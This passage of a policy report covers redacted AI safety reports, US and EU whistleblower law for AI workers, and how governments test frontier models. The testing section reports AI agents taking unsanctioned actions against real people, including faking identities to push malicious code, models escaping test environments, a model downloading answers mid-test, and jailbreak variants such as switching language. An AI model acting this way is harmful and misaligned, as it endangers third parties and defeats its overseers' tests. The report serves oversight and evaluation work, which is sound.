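Byrne is right about that, but sending trade secrets to a committee of politicians is risky. In 2018 another House of Commons committee published internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena Anthropic's evidence, but members of Congress, like MPs, have legal immunity if they reveal it in a debate. It would be safer for committee members to read the report in a supervised room without taking copies. Alternatively, experts from UK AISI, which already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, could read it and brief the committee.

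For future assessments, a government could require four things:

- **A reason for each redaction.** American agencies already do this when someone sues them for records. They give the court an itemised list of what they have withheld and why, and a judge can read the documents in private. The list should include evidence that a company leaves out altogether. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic shared a private supplement with some of the evidence behind its report's claims, and a list of cut passages alone could miss material of that kind.
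- **An unredacted copy for the regulator.** If the material is too sensitive to send, officials can read it at the company. Anthropic has already shown outsiders such copies. For a review in March 2026, METR received five passages that the company had cut from the public version of a report.
- **The evaluator's opinion of the redactions.** An evaluator who has seen the hidden text can judge whether it really would help a rival. METR discussed the redactions in an earlier case, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).
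- **An expiry date.** The company would have to publish each passage after, say, a year unless it could show that the secret was still valuable. By then rivals may have found the same methods themselves, and other researchers could check whether the evaluator's conclusions were right.

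## Protecting employees who report dangers

Employees can read the passages their company redacts, and they often learn of a danger before any auditor or official does. Whistleblower laws encourage them to report it by forbidding employers to retaliate. But most US protections for private-sector workers cover reports of lawbreaking, and many dangers from frontier AI involve no lawbreaking.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose safety tests show that its new model can plan cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards its own staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. If the company had fired an employee for reporting those results to the government, she might have had no legal recourse. California's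 SB 53 has since made some false statements about catastrophic risk illegal, but releasing the model would probably still be legal.

Congress protects private-sector whistleblowers one industry at a time. Aviation, nuclear, mining and food workers have their own laws (Wilson, Gibson et al., *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, 2025), but AI workers have none. Those at publicly traded companies may be able to use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but only to report matters such as securities fraud (Bloomberg Government, *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*). Courts in most states also protect some workers fired for acting in the public interest, but usually require them to identify a specific law that the employer broke.

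New York and Illinois go further and protect workers who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even a legal one. California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, does not. Its general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers only violations of a law or regulation, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. (LawAI is the Institute for Law & AI.)

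### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, even using public facts. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

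A few weeks later, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

In July, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. One of their arguments was that OpenAI had misled investors by breaking its public safety promises. Wilson and colleagues note that this argument would not work against a company that had made no such promises.

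Lawmakers have since tried to fill the gap in three ways:

- **SB 53** includes a chapter on whistleblowers, in force since January 2026.
- **The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025)** is a federal bill from three Republican and three Democratic senators. In June 2026 two of them, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither version by late August.
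- **The EU Whistleblower Directive** of 2019 has applied to breaches of the EU AI Act since August 2, 2026. Member states carry it out through their own laws.

The draft House bill that would override state AI laws for three years would also protect whistleblowers. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes these protections as leading state rules extended nationwide.

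Whistleblower protection has unusually wide support. Bullock and Arnold note that Dean Ball and the investor Martin Casado, who both usually worry about overregulation, reacted favourably to an early version of SB 53. A company can comply mostly by not punishing employees who report dangers, although SB 53 also requires some notices and procedures.

### Who is protected

California law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. It protects reports of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only if they come from a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says this could include a large share of a company's staff or only part of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Security staff have a good claim to be covered, because the whistleblower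 chapter counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it causes any loss of property. An engineer who trains models and happens to notice one behaving deceptively has a weaker claim.

California's law also leaves out contractors, although developers often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models. An earlier draft of SB 53 covered them, along with unpaid advisers. The federal bill covers current and former employees and contractors.

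Neither covers the staff of an outside evaluator such as METR, who work for another organisation and may receive nothing from the developer. The paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes protecting anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. It cites Sarbanes-Oxley, under which the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress had to amend the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

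A developer can punish evaluators for raising a warning by cutting off their access to its models. Protection from dismissal would not prevent this, so a law that covers evaluators should also count it as retaliation.

The EU directive covers the most people. It protects employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, job applicants and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also protects relatives and colleagues who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI thinks protecting family members matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI.

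### Which warnings count

A law that protects only reports of violations is easy to apply but misses most new dangers. The main alternative is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger", a test federal law has used for government employees for decades. Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not required workers to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up, but the test still excludes vague fears about where AI may lead.

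SB 53 sets a much higher bar, because the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, one that could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Few employees could estimate whether a danger they had just discovered would exceed the casualty threshold. The danger must also arise in one of three ways: a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however large it is.

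The federal bill uses the broader test but adds a condition. It protects employees who report a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues would delete those words, which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. Under the current wording, an employee would have to show both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate, while the company could defend almost any response as appropriate. Without the condition, companies would still have a reason to fix problems, because they would risk a lawsuit or an accident.

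Unlike California's law, the bill would also protect employees who report any security lapse that might let someone steal the most advanced AI, even if they cannot show that anyone would be hurt. It could therefore give officials information that SB 53 does not require companies to report. But the only legal violations the bill covers are federal ones, so an employee who told officials that her company was breaking SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections.

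Employees may be wrong about a danger, so a law must also define what they have to believe to be protected. Most of these laws require a reasonable belief, which *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) defines as one that someone with similar expertise would hold in the same circumstances. Illinois requires only good faith, meaning an honest belief. A reasonableness test deters careless accusations, but it should allow for minority views because AI researchers disagree so much about risk.

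Under SB 53, an employee needs only good faith to use a large developer's anonymous reporting channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. LawAI notes that an honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if her identity leaked and the company fired her.

Ganz and Koch also want laws to cover warnings employees give as part of their jobs. Otherwise, a company could argue that a safety researcher who reported a dangerous test result was just doing her job and was not a whistleblower.

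### Whom a worker can tell

Telling the company first is often the fastest way to fix a problem. SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously, to update them monthly on the investigation and to inform directors quarterly. If a report accuses a director, that director does not receive it.

An employee who does not trust the company can report a danger to the government. The federal bill protects reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress. For reports of catastrophic risks, the only government recipients SB 53 lists are California's attorney general and federal authorities. It omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from companies, so an employee who sends her warning there could lose SB 53's protection. California could fix this by adding the office to the list.

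Neither American law protects an employee who goes to the press. The EU directive does in some cases, for example if officials have failed to act in time or the employee reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. Gitau and colleagues recommend a similar rule for the United States. But in their own guide the same month, two of them, Ganz and Koch, recommended against protecting public disclosure because it would be unprecedented in the United States.

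Protecting reports to Congress gives employees a second option if officials ignore a warning, with less risk to secrets than protecting disclosures to the press. A journalist cannot restart a safety test or inspect a model, and nobody can take back a secret once it is published.

### Remedies, rewards and deadlines

Retaliation is hard to prove because employers rarely admit it. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies discriminating against him, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

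SB 53 and the federal bill both shift the burden of proof to the company once an employee shows that her warning probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Under the EU directive, the employee has to show only that she made a report and suffered harm, and the employer must then justify its decision.

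An employee who won under the federal bill would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages that include her legal costs. Doubling her lost pay may do little more than replace her normal pay if much of it is equity. Anthropic's engineers report median pay of about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, according to Gitau and colleagues. If a court counted only salary as lost pay, doubling it would give an engineer between 86% and 112% of her normal total pay. She might also lose equity from earlier years. Courts may count equity as lost pay, but the law is unsettled, and Congress could settle it by adding a sentence to the bill.

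Foreign employees can lose even more, because their right to stay in the United States may depend on their employer. The bill does not mention visas. Gitau and colleagues propose letting these workers stay while their case continues if they can credibly show retaliation. Under SB 53, a court can order a company to stop retaliating against a covered employee before the case is over.

An employee who thinks she has six years to sue under the federal bill may lose her claim after 90 days. The bill appears to give her up to six years, or three years from when she learns the relevant facts, but she must first complain to the Labor Department under the procedures of the aviation whistleblower law. That law gives workers 90 days to complain, and the bill sets no other deadline for this step. Congress should write a longer deadline for the complaint into the bill.

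If the department has not decided within 180 days, she can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. The department can be slow. According to Wilson and colleagues, it took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, who had reported safety problems at Boeing.

None of these AI laws provides rewards for whistleblowers. The SEC, by contrast, pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. Copying this for AI would be difficult because some dangers break no law, so there would be no fine to share. Rewards would work better for reports that a company had broken SB 53 or the EU AI Act.

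### Contracts that silence staff

Even a good law may fail if employees think they have signed away their right to use it. The federal bill makes such waivers unenforceable and lets employees go to court even if their contract requires private arbitration. But an employee may not know that a clause is void, or may not want to pay a lawyer to prove it. A March 2026 report by Congress's Government Accountability Office found that broad secrecy agreements discourage reporting even when nobody can enforce them.

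Forbidding the agreements themselves is more effective. An SEC rule does this for reports about securities violations, and one company paid $18 million for breaking it. SB 53 also forbids developers from making contracts that stop covered employees from giving protected warnings. Developers must tell those employees their rights, for example in a yearly written notice. LawAI doubts that California's penalty of up to $10,000 per violation will deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though an employee's lawsuit could cost the company more. Gitau and colleagues propose adding a federal fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue.

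### One warning under four laws

Suppose an engineer who tests models' hacking skills at a large AI developer in California finds a flaw in the isolated test environment. She thinks the next model could use it to escape, as OpenAI's models did before the Hugging Face breach. Her managers plan to start the test on Monday anyway and promise to watch the logs. Although nobody has broken a law, she warns a government agency on Friday.

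California's general law probably does not protect her, because she is not reporting a violation. If the company's published safety framework promises secure testing, starting the test might violate SB 53. She would then be better protected if she waited until Monday to report it, but by then the model might already have escaped.

SB 53 may protect her. Her job probably makes her a covered employee, and the law lists a model escaping control as one of three kinds of risk. But she needs reasonable cause to believe that a single such escape could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and she must have written to the attorney general or a federal authority.

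**The federal bill** would probably protect her if Congress passed it. A model with strong hacking skills and a way out of its test environment is a specific danger, but the company would reply that watching the logs was an appropriate response. She could also avoid that dispute by arguing that the flaw could let someone steal the model. She should write to a regulator or to Congress, because the Commerce Department's testing centre has no power to regulate and may not count as a "regulatory agency".

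**The EU directive** would apply only if she worked in Europe, for example in the company's Dublin office. It protects reports of breaches that have happened or are very likely to happen. The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, including risk from developing the model, so ignoring the flaw could be a breach. This is less clear if the company never means to sell the model, but the directive would still protect her if she had reasonable grounds to think the law applied.

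| | California's general law | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Employees | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Almost anyone with a work connection |
| **What** | Violations of any law or regulation | Catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | Federal violations; poor responses to serious dangers; security lapses | Actual or likely breaches of the EU AI Act and other listed EU laws |
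| **To whom** | Company or any government agency | Company, state attorney general or federal authority | Company, regulator, law enforcement or Congress | Company or authorities; the public in some cases |
| **Silencing contracts** | Forbids company policies that prevent reports | Forbids the contracts | Makes them unenforceable | Makes them unenforceable |
| **Her Friday warning** | Probably unprotected | Arguable | Probably protected, if enacted | Probably protected in Europe, less clearly for a prototype |

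The simplest improvement would be to protect reports of any substantial and specific danger, without SB 53's casualty threshold or the federal bill's extra condition. An engineer reporting a flaw would then need to explain only the flaw and what the model could do because of it.

### The risk to trade secrets

Companies reasonably fear that whistleblower laws will help employees leak or steal their research. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's engineer to obtain the rival's model weights and training methods. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. An employee could also publish details that helped criminals or hostile states reproduce a dangerous capability.

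In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to competitors or journalists.

The trade-secret immunity also does not clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. The engineer who gave officials a confidential description of the test environment could therefore face a trade-secret claim even if the federal bill protected her job. The bill might not protect her job either, because it covers only a "lawful act" of providing information, and the company could argue that revealing its trade secret was unlawful. A court might reject this argument as defeating the bill's purpose, but few employees would want to take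 that risk. Congress could solve the problem by extending the immunity to confidential reports of substantial and specific dangers.

The EU directive treats disclosing a trade secret as lawful if the report meets the directive's conditions. American immunity covers only disclosures to American officials, so an employee in California who sent a secret to the European AI Office would take a greater risk.

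A designated secure channel would reduce the risk of reports exposing companies' secrets. LawAI suggests that if companies are worried about this, a law could protect only reports to a specific office or hotline able to handle sensitive material. The European AI Office opened a secure channel for AI reports in November 2025. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, so a rival cannot use one to obtain them.

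If the law protects reports to only one office, an employee has no other protected way to report a danger when that office ignores her. A law could instead protect a basic warning to any regulator or member of Congress, and require her to send technical secrets only through the secure channel. It could also limit protection to material she reasonably needs to explain the danger, which would usually include a test log but almost never a copy of the model's weights.

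Most warnings don't require revealing many secrets. The engineer can say that the test environment has an open connection, that the model can probably find it and that the test starts on Monday. Wilson and colleagues say there are few known cases of whistleblowers revealing trade secrets, but they do not count the cases and companies may not disclose them, so this is only modest reassurance.

### How well whistleblowing works

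The best-known evidence comes from finance. Between 2012 and mid-2025, the SEC awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, Bullock and Arnold report, an average of about $5 million each. A few very large awards raise that average, including one of $279 million in 2023. The total shows that insiders often provide information the SEC can use, even in a heavily regulated industry, but not how much fraud the programme prevented or how many people would have come forward without a reward.

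Ganz and Koch, citing a 2018 law review article, write that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. These numbers closely match those in an older survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which counted tips from customers and suppliers as well as employees. Only about half the tips came from employees, so employees may have uncovered roughly 20% of the frauds, not much more than the auditors did. The survey also could not include frauds that nobody discovered.

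These figures may not carry over to AI safety. Fraud breaks a known law and usually leaves records, so an investigator can check whether a tip was right. A warning that a model may escape is a forecast, and if the company fixes the flaw, nobody may ever know whether the model would have used it. Frontier developers also have small specialised teams, so a manager may easily guess who reported a problem.

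Tips from insiders may matter even more in AI than in finance, because banks have experienced regulators and compulsory audits, while American officials have few other ways to learn what happens inside an AI company. A single tip about a dangerous model could also matter more than hundreds of tips about accounting.

Evidence on retaliation complaints is discouraging but old. The legal scholar Richard Moberly found that employees won only 3.6% of Sarbanes-Oxley cases at the first stage during the law's first three years. That figure excludes settlements, which may have compensated other workers, and Congress has since strengthened the law. The early dismissals still show that a law's definitions can decide the outcome, since many workers lost before anyone examined whether their employer had punished them for speaking up.

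Surveys of AI staff offer only anecdotes so far. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey in which one employee "had no knowledge of available whistleblower mechanisms" and believed that using them would have broken a confidentiality agreement. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" instead of dismissal. Wilson and colleagues give no percentages or sample size, so it is unclear how many staff share these fears. Koch, a co-author, runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.

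### Who reads the warning

An employee takes a large personal risk for nothing if the official who receives her warning cannot understand it. For example, an engineer might report that a planned test of an AI model involves a misconfigured proxy, a computer that passes requests between networks. A lawyer in the attorney general's office could mistake this for a routine software fault. Someone who has run such tests would ask what the proxy connects to, whether earlier models had tried to use it and whether the company could postpone the test.

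The office also needs the power to act. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An official could still call the company or alert another agency, but could not necessarily make the company delay Monday's test.

Ganz and Koch say potential whistleblowers stay silent mainly because they believe nobody will act. They recommend deadlines like those in the EU directive, which requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. Those deadlines suit a fraud inquiry better than the engineer's warning, which would be out of date before anyone acknowledged it. An agency that receives AI warnings should have a technical expert available every day to pick out the urgent ones.

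Officials must also protect her identity when they follow up. If they ask about the proxy on Friday afternoon, the company will know someone on her team has talked. In an emergency they may have to ask anyway, preferably after consulting her. With more time, they could send every frontier developer the same questions about how it isolates its tests, and find out whether others have the same flaw.

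## Testing a frontier model, step by step

Officials can test a model themselves when a company calls it safe and one of the company's engineers disagrees. To test a model before release, they choose a question, agree on access with the developer and build a contained environment. They then draw out the model's full capabilities, compare the results with a baseline, report to the developer and retest whatever it fixes.

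### Choosing the question

Testers should ask about a specific attacker, harm and point of comparison, because "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. For example, could someone with no hacking skills take over a small company's network with this model, and could they have done it with last year's? Testers should also write down which result would worry them before they see any, because it is tempting to change the threshold afterwards.

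Testers need to choose a measurement that fits the question they want to answer. The company Scale AI worked with CAISSI to build DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on chemistry that people could use for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% of the 600 questions correctly. Models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous, which is relevant to assessing their safeguards.

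But a score of 67% does not show whether a novice could make a chemical weapon. For that, testers have to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it. The most direct way is to give one group the model and another only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, and compare what they achieve. Such studies are slow, and the method is still unsettled. CAISSI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, only on November 24, 2026, and is taking comments until February 22.

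A test can also be too narrow if it uses only one language. In November 2025 CAISI tested how much the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Communist Party talking points. It matched about 26% of them when asked in Chinese and 7% in English, so someone testing only in English would have thought it fairly uncensored. Refusals of dangerous requests may also vary between languages.

### Agreeing access

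What a tester can conclude depends on what the developer hands over.

| Access | What the tester can do | What this can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary interface** | Use the product as a customer would | What the public can get from it | Whether the model lacks an ability or a filter hides it |
| **Version without safeguards** | Run the same tests with filters and refusals off | What someone who defeats the safeguards could do | How hard they are to defeat |
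| **Written reasoning** | Read the notes the model writes as it works | Often, whether it failed, refused, cheated or noticed the test | Anything it did not write down |
| **Weights** | Run, retrain and examine the model on other machines | What a thief could do with it | How well the developer's own filters and monitoring work |

A tester who has the model's weights may still need to use the ordinary interface to see how the finished product behaves, because many safeguards are separate programs on the developer's servers.

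Testing without safeguards matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. CAISI (2026) tested the safeguards of one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found them mixed. It added that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are.

The two sides also need to agree on which version the government will test, how many requests it may make, whether the developer can watch and who may publish the results. Practical limits can weaken a test as much as legal ones. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its weights were public. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their tests, so *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases its estimate of the model's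 overall hacking ability on a single benchmark.

### Containing the model

A model that is good at hacking may attack something outside the test. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires, on machines that testers use once and then discard. Testers should restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, tell it the limits of the task and be able to shut it down quickly. They should also expect agents to find and exploit configuration errors frequently. (The NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

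In July 2026 UK AISI set agents a hacking challenge with open internet access and the developers' filters switched off. It ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

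UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of anything. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. This mistake cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

The actions began on July 25. On July 28, data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, set off a general security alarm, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Monitoring designed for the test might have stopped them days earlier. UK AISI says that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It had also received a recent warning when OpenAI admitted its models' part in the Hugging Face breach, four days before the actions began.

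Cutting off internet access completely would make a test safer but less realistic, since real attackers are online. UK AISI is now building finer controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not try hard enough. They may have written poor instructions, left out a tool or stopped too early. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to avoid these mistakes.

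Test results depend heavily on how much computing the model is allowed to use. Testers measure this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model must take over in 32 steps. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was still improving when it reached the limit. An attacker with more money might therefore have got further.

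CAISI tends to report lower scores than other evaluators on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. CAISI (2026) attributes the gap to differences in instructions, in the software around the model and in token budgets. An evaluator can check its set-up inexpensively by reproducing a result that the developer has published. CAISI did this on a science benchmark before trusting its set-up for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

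A score also needs a baseline. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. The estimate is rough, but it shows that the task is more than a quick exercise. Earlier models are easier to use as a baseline, because testers can run them under the same conditions.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not stated |
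| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None by April 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April version) | 22 | 3 in 10 |
| Best US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The averages are harder to interpret than they look because later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). A model that reaches step 17 has therefore done less than half the work.

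The complete takeovers show that Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 can attack a small, poorly defended network on their own once someone has given them a way in. They don't show that either model could attack a well-defended network, because the simulated one has no defenders and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the network's ordinary office computers, so UK AISI learned little about how well it could attack the industrial part.

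### Using questions the model has not seen

Once benchmark questions are online, they can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also tune a model for well-known tests. A high score may then reflect memory more than ability.

CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 is the clearest published example of a government's test results differing from a developer's. DeepSeek's figures made the model look about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

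CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 from its published weights on rented cloud computers and tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Two were not public. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the other, a set of visual puzzles, they scored 46% and 79%. Their scores were closer on GPQA-Diamond, a public science benchmark, at 90% and 96%.

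To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The method finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. If GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 would solve it about 7% of the time.

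Leaked questions probably do not explain all of the gap. DeepSeek V4 also did badly on a hacking benchmark that CAISI did not count among its unseen ones, scoring an estimated 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%. The eight-month figure is an average that gives five fields equal weight, and in mathematics all four models that CAISI compared scored 90% or more, so those tests hardly separated them. The evaluation measured general ability and did not test whether the model refuses dangerous requests or how much it would help a terrorist.

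Private questions are the obvious remedy. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July NIST announced a platform that grades models on exclusive data. But a developer that hosts the model can record every question the government sends, so the questions stay private only if everyone uses them carefully.

Models can also look up answers during a test. When NIST examined transcripts from 498 programming tasks, it found two in which OpenAI's o3 had downloaded a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. Two cases would barely change a score, and evaluators could not have found them from the score alone.

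### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers attack a model's safeguards 300 times and never get through. If the true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^300. Testers usually want 95% confidence, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.01

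The safeguards could therefore still fail about 1% of the time. For large numbers of trials, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. The table shows how slowly it falls as the number of trials grows.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with this, at 95% confidence | Failures at that rate in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
| 41 | 7% | 7,000 |
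| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The joint test produced a real example of the second row. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks based on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, while the best models did so in an average of 20. Kimi K3 is clearly weaker, but it might still succeed on up to 7% of similar tasks.

Agencies can afford thousands of trials when each is a short question, but long simulated attacks cost far more. At 100 million tokens each, 3,000 attempts at The Last Ones would use 300 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $300,000 for one model on one simulation, which helps explain why the agencies made only ten attempts.

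Even 300 trials may provide less evidence than they seem to, because the calculation assumes they are independent. If testers use 30 different prompts ten times each, and each prompt either always works or never does, they have effectively run only 30 trials, and the limit rises to about 10%. In UK AISI's July test, one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so those runs were not independent either.

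The trials also have to resemble use after release. ExecutiveGov, summarising NIST guidance, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. Attackers make this problem worse because they do not choose requests at random. Someone who finds the one prompt in a thousand that works will reuse it and tell others, so a failure rate of 0.1% may offer little protection. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test.

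All this makes it easier to show that a model has a dangerous capability than to show that it lacks one. If a model takes over a simulated network even once, and testers confirm that it didn't cheat, they have shown that it can do so. A failed attempt shows only that the model failed with those tools, instructions and token limits. Testers who report "we found no dangerous capability" should therefore say how thoroughly they tested for one.

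### Reporting to the developer and retesting

A useful report gives the developer enough to reproduce each problem: the exact model version, the prompts, the full transcript and how often the attack worked. These details amount to instructions for an attack, so testers should send the report over a secure channel. The developer should be able to correct factual errors before the government publishes anything, but not to change the conclusions.

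In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI, an attacker who exploited both flaws and also tricked the model could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

The less often an attack worked before a fix, the more retesting the fix needs. If the attack worked half the time, ten attempts in a row would fail by luck only about once in a thousand times. If it worked 1% of the time, testers need about 300 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the fix made any difference.

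Testers should also try variations of the reported request, since a developer in a hurry may block the exact wording and leave the weakness. A request the model now refuses in English may still work in Chinese or when split into several harmless-looking parts. Testers should also check that the model still answers legitimate requests. A model that refuses every question about chemistry would pass the safety test but be useless to chemists, so its developer would soon loosen the filter.

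### Fitting the work into 30 days

The June 2026 executive order gives the US government up to 30 days with a volunteered model before selected partners receive it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Two evaluations suggest how much testing is possible in that time. UK AISI and CAISI published preliminary results on Kimi K3 a week after its release, and CAISI finished a broader assessment of GLM-5.2, covering general abilities, hacking and safeguards, in 22 days. Neither evaluation had to include time for the developer to fix problems.

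The durations below are invented but plausible, and they assume that each step waits for the one before.

| Step | Full programme | 30-day version |
|---|---|---|
| Choose questions and agree access | 10 days | Finished before the model arrives |
| Set up and check the environment | 5 days | 3 days |
| Draw out and measure abilities | 20 days | 10 days |
| Attack the safeguards | 15 days | 7 days |
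| Compare people with and without the model | 60 days | Dropped |
| Write the report | 5 days | 3 days |
| Wait for the developer's fixes | 10 days | 5 days |
| Retest | 5 days | 2 days |
| **Total** | **130 days** | **30 days** |

The study with human participants is the biggest loss, because it is the best evidence on whether a model would help a novice build a weapon. A government could run the study on the developer's previous model, then use the short window to measure how much the new model improves on it. This is a reasonable substitute only if the improvement is small.

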